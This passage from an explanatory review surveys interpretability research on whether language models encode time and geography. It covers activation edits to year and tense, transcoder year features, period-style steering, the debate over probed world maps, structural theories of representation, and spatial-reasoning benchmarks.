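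In Hausa, models that broke up dates more were much worse at date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97. In English, the correlation was only −0.17, perhaps because models see enough English text to learn to put the pieces back together. The probe score's correlation with accuracy across all three tasks was 0.77 in English but only 0.10 in Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that broken-up dates limit models in languages with little training text, while the arrangement of dates limits them in languages with more, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A model that is better overall could have straighter timelines and more correct answers without using the timelines to produce the answers. Li and colleagues did not intervene on activations either.

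### The year a model takes to be the present

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, intervened and measured the effect on verb tense. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

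Simple word counts from the training text imply a present year close to the one the models imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that follow the exact phrase "In [year] there" in text used for the second stage of training OLMo 2, a family of open models. The counts implied a present year of 2024. The one-billion-parameter model implied 2023, and the seven-billion-parameter model implied 2024. Word patterns in the training text can therefore explain this behaviour without a separate record of the present year.

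To find out where the larger model represents the relevant information, they looked for a single direction $u$, of length 1, along which they could swap the activation for one year with that for another:

$$h' = h + (u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token of the year in one prompt, and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the matching activation from a prompt with a different year. If $h$ has a value of 2 along $u$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ has a value of 5, the edit changes the 2 to 5 and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. The researchers trained $u$ to make such swaps produce the correct tense, then tested it on pairs of prompts not used in training.

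They found a working direction from layer 4 to layer 22. Swaps along random directions gave the correct tense 14 percent of the time, which is the share of pairs in which both years call for the same tense. The same procedure never worked on a model with random weights, so the effect depends on something the model has learned.

But unlike the edits to Popper's birth year, this experiment does not test whether the model represents years in order, because the output has only two categories, past and not past. A direction that marks each year as before or after the end of the training data would work as well as a full timeline, and swapping 1200 for 1900 should make no difference.

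Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether the direction is specific to years. They took source activations from four-digit numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and from words in phrases such as "In Amsterdam there". In a further test, they wrote the original year prompts in capitals. The table shows, for some of the layers, the share of swaps that produced the expected tense.

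| Layer | Number from a sum | Word instead of a year | Years, prompt in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 26 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

In the early layers, swapping in a number from a sum works as well as swapping in a year, so the direction there responds to any number that looks like a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that it becomes specific to time in later layers, where these swaps stop working. The other columns make that doubtful, because by layer 22, swaps between real years in capitals work hardly better than swaps with numbers from sums, and words do just as well. The direction may transfer less well to any new kind of prompt. The numbers they swapped in were also all between 1066 and 2001, so the swaps tested only whether a number could make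 the model use the past tense.

A model can also state the present year when asked, and that year is largely separate from the one its verbs imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues began prompts to a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model with an instruction giving the current year, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year for 94.6 percent of them, but its verbs shifted to the right year for only 1.7 percent. The researchers also edited the model's parameters. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of all eight targets, which ranged from 1988 to 2223, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year changed it exactly as intended and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. The model therefore does not rely on a single stored present year for both its grammar and its answers.

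### Suppressing and amplifying year features

The right answer to a question can also depend on the year it mentions. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied this mainly in Gemma 2, with questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation of one model component with many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, such as one for numbers beginning with 20, and about 40 others that were specific to each year.

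Some of the year-specific features seemed to represent events more than dates. One responded to text about the coronavirus pandemic and another to the names of politicians and celebrities. We would expect this if the model partly identifies a year by what people wrote about it.

Govindan and colleagues first suppressed the 31 shared features in questions that stated a year. They added 1 to each feature's value and multiplied the result by −2, so a value of 3 became −8. They call this ablation, although they did not set the features to zero. In a separate experiment, they tried to steer the model towards a chosen year by amplifying that year's features in questions that used phrases such as "most recently" instead of a year. They again added 1 to each value but multiplied the result by 5, so a value of 3 became 20.

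The table shows the probability of the answer suited to a question without a year, minus the probability of the answer for the specific year. A negative number means the model assigns a higher probability to the answer for the specific year.

| Year | Shared features suppressed | 31 random features suppressed | Year's own features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.052 → 0.035 | −0.052 → −0.048 | 0.063 → −0.030 |
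| 2021 | −0.062 → 0.053 | −0.062 → −0.059 | 0.073 → 0.002 |
| 2022 | −0.051 → 0.045 | −0.051 → −0.047 | 0.069 → 0.013 |
| 2023 | −0.072 → 0.042 | −0.072 → −0.059 | 0.068 → −0.068 |
| 2024 | −0.012 → 0.012 | −0.012 → −0.006 | 0.041 → 0.041 |

Suppressing the shared features made the model stop favouring the stated year in every case, while suppressing random features as a control changed little. Edits this strong still cause some general damage. For 2020, the F1 score, which measures how well answers match the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.74 with random features suppressed and to 0.38 with the shared ones suppressed. The model scored 0.51 on questions without any year, so suppressing the shared features not only made it ignore the year but also made other wrong answers more likely.

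Govindan and colleagues describe the effects of amplification as small, with shifts of 0.002 to 0.011, but the shifts in their results, shown above, range from 0 to 0.136. By those figures, amplification moved the probabilities about as far as suppression did for several of the years. It improved the answers themselves less, closing only 18 to 59 percent of the gap in F1 score between questions without a year and questions with one.

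The contrast is weak evidence on whether removing time information is easier than adding it, because the two experiments changed different features. Suppressing general features for year-like numbers may just stop the model from reading the date in the question. Amplifying the features for 2022 has to supply a missing date. Govindan and colleagues amplified them at nearly every token, while phrases such as "most recently" still pointed to the present.

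### Steering a text into another period

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, changed the period in which a model seems to be writing. They divided English into Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern, and used similar periods for Chinese. For each period before the modern one, they averaged a model's activations while it wrote in the manner of that period and subtracted the average for modern writing. They combined this difference with a similar one from real historical texts, then added the result to the model's activations as it answered modern questions.

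When the model was pushed towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The edits also made the model better at predicting real texts from the matching period. In the main test on Qwen2.5-14B, an average of 26 percent of the people, things and ideas the edited model mentioned still came from after the intended period.

Such edits clearly affect the output, but they are mostly evidence about style. Old English is almost a different language from modern English, so a model could change its spelling, grammar and subject matter without placing anything on a timeline. An and colleagues tried to separate style from date by removing the main directions for style from their edits. For the oldest period, the answers then included more material from later periods, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate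 style from date. They also describe the activations as forming a continuous path through history, but they drew that path through the averages of just four broad periods, so it does not show whether the model distinguishes 1720 from 1780.

### Compared with edits to places

Heinzerling and Inui provide the fairest comparison between dates and places because they used the same model, method and score for both. Their edits moved stated birth years much more reliably than stated longitudes, with scores of 0.84 and 0.55. The experiments on tense and on year features also included controls with random directions or random features. Chen and colleagues did not report such controls when they edited city positions and measured GPT-Neo's next word. The evidence that language models use the information researchers edit is therefore stronger for dates than for places.

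Edits to birth year worked more reliably than edits to longitude, but this may be partly due to the form of the answer. Birth years are positive numbers that run in one direction, whereas longitude has negative values and jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. A general direction in the model from small numbers to large ones would therefore help much more with editing years. Edits to elevation were slightly more reliable than edits to birth year, although heights have nothing to do with time. The birth-year edits are therefore not clearly stronger evidence of an internal timeline.

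Questions whose answers are not numbers would help to rule out this explanation. Suppose a researcher changes the model's representation of Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1802. If the model works from a timeline, it should name Francis II, not Franz Joseph, as the emperor in Vienna when Popper was born, and put Popper's birth before Albert Einstein's instead of after it. Heinzerling and Inui raised the question of whether birth-year directions are connected to how models answer questions like the one about Einstein, but left it for later work.

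## What would count as an internal map

Editing a language model's activations can change the dates it states and, less reliably, the places. Whether this is evidence of a map depends on how "map" is defined, and the people who first argued over the Llama-2 results did not all use the same definition.

### "Literal world models"

Gurnee and Tegmark softened their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the October 2023 abstract, they wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the published abstract, they instead write that further investigation is needed and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". In the introduction, they add that representations of space and time are not by themselves a dynamic causal model of the world.

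"Language Models Represent Space and Time" still uses some of the stronger language. It describes the project as an attempt to extract "an actual map of the world", and the caption to its main plots calls them "spatial and temporal world models". It also still presents a choice between a model that has learned superficial statistics and one that has learned something that reflects the real world. Much of the later dispute is about whether one rules out the other.

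### Cities in the Atlantic

In *Muddles about Models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. The main objection is that something can correlate with location without representing it. Sentences about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, and sentences about the Great Lakes often mention both Chicago and Milwaukee, so even very simple programs can roughly locate these cities. Marcus also pointed to errors no competent person would make, since the published map puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic.

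The misplaced cities are weaker evidence against an internal map than they seem, because the probe can produce such errors by itself. For example, Birmingham is the name of a city in Alabama (33.5° N, 86.8° W) and another in England (52.5° N, 1.9° W). If an activation fits both equally well, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two positions, 43° N, 44° W, in the middle of the North Atlantic. The probe can give this position even if the model represents no city there. Inaccuracy alone does not rule out a map either, since the students from Memphis also drew distorted maps of American cities.

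Marcus quotes a more useful suggestion from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that the probe places correctly. If the model computes distances from the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. Davis would bet "very long odds" against that error, and would count a correct answer as evidence that the model does not use the map.

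A correct answer would be ambiguous, though, because the probe may have misread a position that the model represents accurately. An answer with the same error as the probe would be much more informative. Suppose the probe places many cities too far east. If the model's answers also put those cities too far from places to their west and too close to places to their east, the decoded positions and the answers would very probably have a common source.

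Davis also objected that the decoded longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees, as if the Earth had an edge in the Pacific. This describes the quantity that the researchers asked the probe to predict and may not describe the model. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted probes to positions on a three-dimensional globe instead:

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\; \cos\phi\sin\lambda,\; \sin\phi)$$

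Here $\phi$ is latitude and $\lambda$ is longitude. Two points on the equator at 179° E and 179° W have longitudes that differ by 358 degrees, but on the globe they are about 220 kilometres apart. With activations from Llama-3-8B, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres), measured in a straight line through the Earth. Leaving out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, because the model could not name their countries, made the test easier. The result answers the objection about the edge, but as another decoding result, it does not show that the model uses a globe.

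### The sceptical argument

The comparison with static word vectors gives the sceptics an argument with two premises:

1. Static word vectors, which come from text statistics alone, are enough for a linear probe to estimate where places are.
2. Whatever is in those vectors, it is not a map.
3. Therefore, a successful probe does not show that a language model contains a map.

The first premise is largely true, although the best static vectors gave much larger typical errors than Llama-2. The second premise is harder to assess because it depends on what "map" means.

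If a map is any arrangement in which nearby places have similar representations and distant places have different ones, static word vectors may contain one. Location affects which places writers mention together, and compressing the counts of these joint mentions can preserve such a pattern, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year. If text statistics approximately reflect the distances between places, a model that learns the statistics also learns much of the geography, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it has learned.

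Now suppose that a map must also be used, for example to help produce answers about distance. Static vectors produce no answers, so the second premise is then true of them. But the comparison with them becomes unnecessary, because a probe could not have shown that a language model uses a map even if static vectors had scored zero. Under either definition of a map, the word-vector result does not show that language models lack maps.

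In a comment on jacob_drori's post, the writer Gwern said that this reasoning can go in either direction. Some people take it as obvious that word2vec has no world model and conclude that similar findings in language models are nothing special, but others could conclude from the same findings that word2vec has learned something about the world too.

The reply to the second premise is limited because text records what people write about, and only indirectly where things are. Réunion, for example, is a French department in the Indian Ocean, about 200 kilometres from Mauritius and more than 9,000 from Paris. If writers mention it mostly alongside other parts of France, a compressed record of text will place it too close to Europe. A model that follows word associations should make this mistake, but one that infers positions from what the text states should not. Such cases are rare, so they hardly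 affect an R² computed over tens of thousands of places.

### Structure that a system exploits

Philosophers have a theory that separates the two meanings of "map". On a structural account of representation, one thing represents another partly because relations among its parts match relations among the parts of the other. For distances, a simple version of the match is

$$d(a,b) < d(a,c) \quad\text{whenever}\quad D(A,B) < D(A,C)$$

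where $d$ is the distance between two activations and $D$ is the distance between the places $A$, $B$ and $C$ that they stand for.

A match of this kind is easy to find. If any three objects are on a desk, with a different distance between each pair, one object belongs to both the closest pair and the furthest pair. If we call that object Madrid, the one closest to it Paris, and the third Rome, the order of the three distances matches the order of the distances between the cities, but nobody would say that the desk represents Europe.

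Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory to language models and concludes that a structural match counts as representation only if the system also exploits it, meaning that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strong connections to each other, and several models of how rats plan routes use those connections to find the shortest path.

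Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in dividing exploitation into two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. In Shea's counterexample, slight differences in the colour of neurons might happen to match some relations in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, success must depend on how well the internal relations match the outside ones. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids, and the frog's brain might even respond to those states, but the match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

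Williams then gives two rival explanations for any match between a language model and the world. It could be a coincidence or a side effect of something else that the model exploits. For example, if a model uses relations that match the statistics of words, and those statistics match the Earth, its activations will match the Earth too. For Llama-2, the probes' success on thousands of new names makes coincidence very unlikely, but it does not rule out a side effect.

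Testing the first condition requires changing the relations between activations. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models name capital cities. They extracted the vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", then added it while the model was processing other countries. With "China", the model tended towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The added vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The experiment suggests that models can use a consistent offset between activations. But being a capital is not a spatial relation, and sensitivity to one kind of offset does not imply sensitivity to distance. The edits that changed the longitudes Llama-2 gave are closer to the evidence needed, although they may have shifted a general representation of numerical size.

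### A map and a list of countries

The theory also explains why a list of countries with coordinates falls short of a map. A model that stored only each town's country and the central position of each country would place Strasbourg, in France, nearly 800 kilometres from Kehl, in Germany, because that is the distance between the centres of the two countries. Kehl is actually about 5 kilometres from Strasbourg, on the other side of the Rhine. The model would also place Strasbourg at the same point as Brest, on the Atlantic coast of France, although the two towns are about 900 kilometres apart.

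A list that includes coordinates for every town can hold as much information as a map. To count as having an internal map, a model must also use those coordinates to calculate. It could instead store each distance as a separate fact, but for 1,000 towns that takes 499,500 distances, whereas a latitude and longitude for each town take only 2,000 numbers. A model that calculates from positions can also work out the distance from a new town to each of the other 1,000 once it learns where the new town is, while a model that stores distances has to learn 1,000 more facts.

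A model with a usable map should give mutually consistent answers, including about pairs of places that no text has compared. Park's network failed a test of this kind when it learned the distances to the cities of Atlantis but could not use them in its other tasks.

### Success at what?

Williams's second condition is hard to apply to models trained on text, because it isn't obvious what task they are performing. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still named Warsaw would be wrong about the capital, but it would correctly predict what people write. If the model's task is to answer questions, its success depends on how well its internal structure matches the world, whereas success at predicting the next word depends only on the match with text.

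The two standards agree for most places, but they can differ. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, although Nevada as a whole is east of California. If most writers got this wrong, a perfect predictor of text would get it wrong too.

Williams looks for an answer in how training shaped the model. Initial training strengthens whatever makes the actual next word more probable, so its standard of success is how well the model predicts text. Many models then have a second stage in which people compare pairs of responses, and training favours the kind people prefer. This gives a different standard, because people can prefer an answer for being true. However, Gurnee and Tegmark used the base Llama-2 models, which had only the first stage.

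A further question is what makes an internal structure represent the Earth. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) compare the problem to learning Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and argue that the central one is reference, the link between a representation and what it picks out. In their view, some language models have this link because of their causal history, particularly if they have been through the second stage of training. They think a model can have it without cameras or a body, but they do not claim that a grounded model understands anything.

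Louwerse and Benesh recovered a rough map of Middle-earth from word statistics in Tolkien's novels, just as others had done for the United States. Middle-earth does not exist, so a map-like arrangement is not enough to establish that it refers to a real place. A probe is therefore the wrong tool for testing whether Llama-2's representations are "grounded", a word that Gurnee and Tegmark use in their published abstract.

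*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the stricter position that the significance of any internal world model depends entirely on how people interpret it. Every model of the world leaves something out, and the paper argues that nothing inside the system determines which omissions are acceptable. If that is right, no experiment could show that a model's map has meaning of its own. But experiments could still show whether the model calculates its answers from an arrangement of places, without settling what meaning is.

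### Tests of remembered geography

Some researchers have looked for signs of a map in models' answers alone. *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, an essay that Willison (2025) credits to an author called henry, asked models whether each point on a global grid of coordinates was land or water, and plotted the probability of "land". The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, answered "land" everywhere. The plot for the 7-billion-parameter version showed rough, separate land masses, and the plots for much larger models showed recognisable continents.

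One argument that the models were not just recalling coordinates from their training text is based on the shape of the land in their maps. Text gives coordinates mostly for inhabited places, so a model that had memorised them should put spots of land around cities, but the smaller models produced large, smooth ovals. This is reasonable evidence that they fill in the space between known points. It is weaker evidence that they connect coordinates with places, because a model that treats 13 as lying between 12 and 14 could fill in land between two known coordinates without linking either to a city. One Qwen map has a cross along the lines where the two coordinates are the same number, which has nothing to do with geography.

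A reader of the essay suggested also asking models to draw the world as an image file, to check whether the same errors appear. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters made Australia far too large. If it also drew Australia far too large in an image file and overestimated the distance from Perth to Sydney, all three answers would probably depend on one stored map.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, directly tested the consistency of models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters by asking whether one electoral ward in a British city was north of another, close to it or on its border. They paired each question with its opposite and gave credit only if the model answered both correctly. A model that answers yes to every question therefore scores zero, even though half its answers are right.

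The models were moderately accurate on multiple-choice questions but scored poorly on the pairs. Researchers could still use linear probes to decode these relations from most of the models, and the decoding carried over to another part of the country. Once again, they could decode more than the models reliably used. Adding measurements to the questions, including an exact threshold for "close", did not help. Those questions supplied the facts, so missing geographic knowledge cannot explain the failure on them. The low consistency may partly reflect how small models handle questions, and it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

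The third kind of evidence is generalisation to unseen regions. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* reports that small recent models knew little about particular locations in Los Angeles and London. Chu and colleagues then used text from Airbnb listings to train the models to describe a location from its coordinates, withholding whole areas of each city. They compared the models' descriptions of the withheld areas with the real ones, and with those produced by a simple method that copied descriptions from the four nearest known locations. The scores for Gemma 4 measure similarity of meaning, and higher is better.

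| Method | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the four nearest | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Gemma 4, grid-square labels | 0.489 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 4, coordinates as text | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4, continuous encoding | 0.545 | 0.562 |

The grid labels did not indicate which squares were adjacent, and models given them did worse than copying. With ordinary written coordinates, the models beat copying, so they had learned something about how neighbourhoods vary across the city. The continuous encoding turns each location into a list of numbers designed to preserve spatial relations. It helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more than Gemma, raising gpt-oss-20b's score in Los Angeles from 0.533 to 0.552.

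This tests whether a model uses spatial structure more directly than decoding does, because success in a withheld area depends on using relations between locations. But a model can also beat copying by writing a typical description that suits most of the city, because a copied description may mention a landmark that is miles away. Chu and colleagues checked for this by using the generated descriptions to train a separate program that locates places from text. Descriptions generated from written coordinates did not consistently improve the program. Descriptions from Gemma with the continuous encoding raised the share of London locations found within the top-ranked 1 percent of the area from 55.1 to 56.0 percent. Because the models learned this geography from coordinates during the extra training, the results show what such models can learn, not what ordinary text had already taught them.

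### Layouts described in a prompt

A model can also reason about places it has only just read about, which is a different ability because it doesn't require recalling where anything is. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions about invented scenes. The models had to work out, for example, that someone walking along the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, while someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east.

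OpenAI's o1 did best, with 92 percent correct, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight directions. Accuracy also varied with details, such as whether the person was walking or unicycling, that should not affect a model that works out each answer from a layout. Questions about which side of a road something was on were the hardest, and o1 got only 55 percent of them right. GPT-4.5 got all of these wrong and every other question right, which made Cohn and Blackwell suspect that its training data included their test.

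The best score in their previous study, about a year earlier, was 60 percent, and the newest model they tested dates from April 2025. Their results therefore do not show the limits of current models. Nor do the results of MapEval, a 2025 test that *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) summarises. None of the 30 models tested answered more than 67 percent of its 700 map questions correctly, and they did worst on distance, direction and routes. MapEval also mixes the two abilities, since some of its tasks supply map images or let models look up information.

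In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of small models that read about layouts and answered questions without writing out any reasoning. In English, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 49 percent of questions about relative positions right, and a probe could read those positions from its middle layers with an R² of 0.37. The probe did about as well on Llama-3-8B (0.38), but that model got only 4 percent of the questions right. Llama may have failed to use information present in its activations, but 4 percent is so low for multiple-choice questions that it may simply have answered in the wrong format.

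Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They tested whether the activation pattern for "above and right" was the sum of the patterns for "above" and "right", as it would be for directions in real space. The cosine similarity between the pattern and the sum was 0.99 after they reduced the activations to three dimensions, but about 0.40 in the full activations, so this geometry describes only a small part of what the model computes.

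They also report that the model uses these directions, citing edits that pushed activations towards a chosen relation. They counted an edit as successful if the right word appeared in the output. An edit that only made the word "above" more likely would pass this test without changing any internal representation of where the objects are.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how models combine stated relations to infer new ones. They tested 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters on family trees, rankings and similar structures. In one experiment, a model read that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model then behaved as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the models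 represent the structure separately from the names.

Despite the paper's title, the models mostly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. Suppose a model reads that Ashby is north of Burton and Burton is north of Colby. A model using coordinates would give each town a position and compare Ashby's with Colby's, while one using links would keep the two statements and join them when asked. Both methods give the right answer, so a correct inference about two places does not by itself show that a model has a map.

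Models may represent geography learned in training differently from a layout described in a prompt. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that models store facts from training as features attached to a name. The probes on bare place names are consistent with this, because a prompt containing only "Cairo" gives the model no relations to combine. A model could therefore have something like coordinates for real cities and still reason about an invented layout one stated relation at a time.
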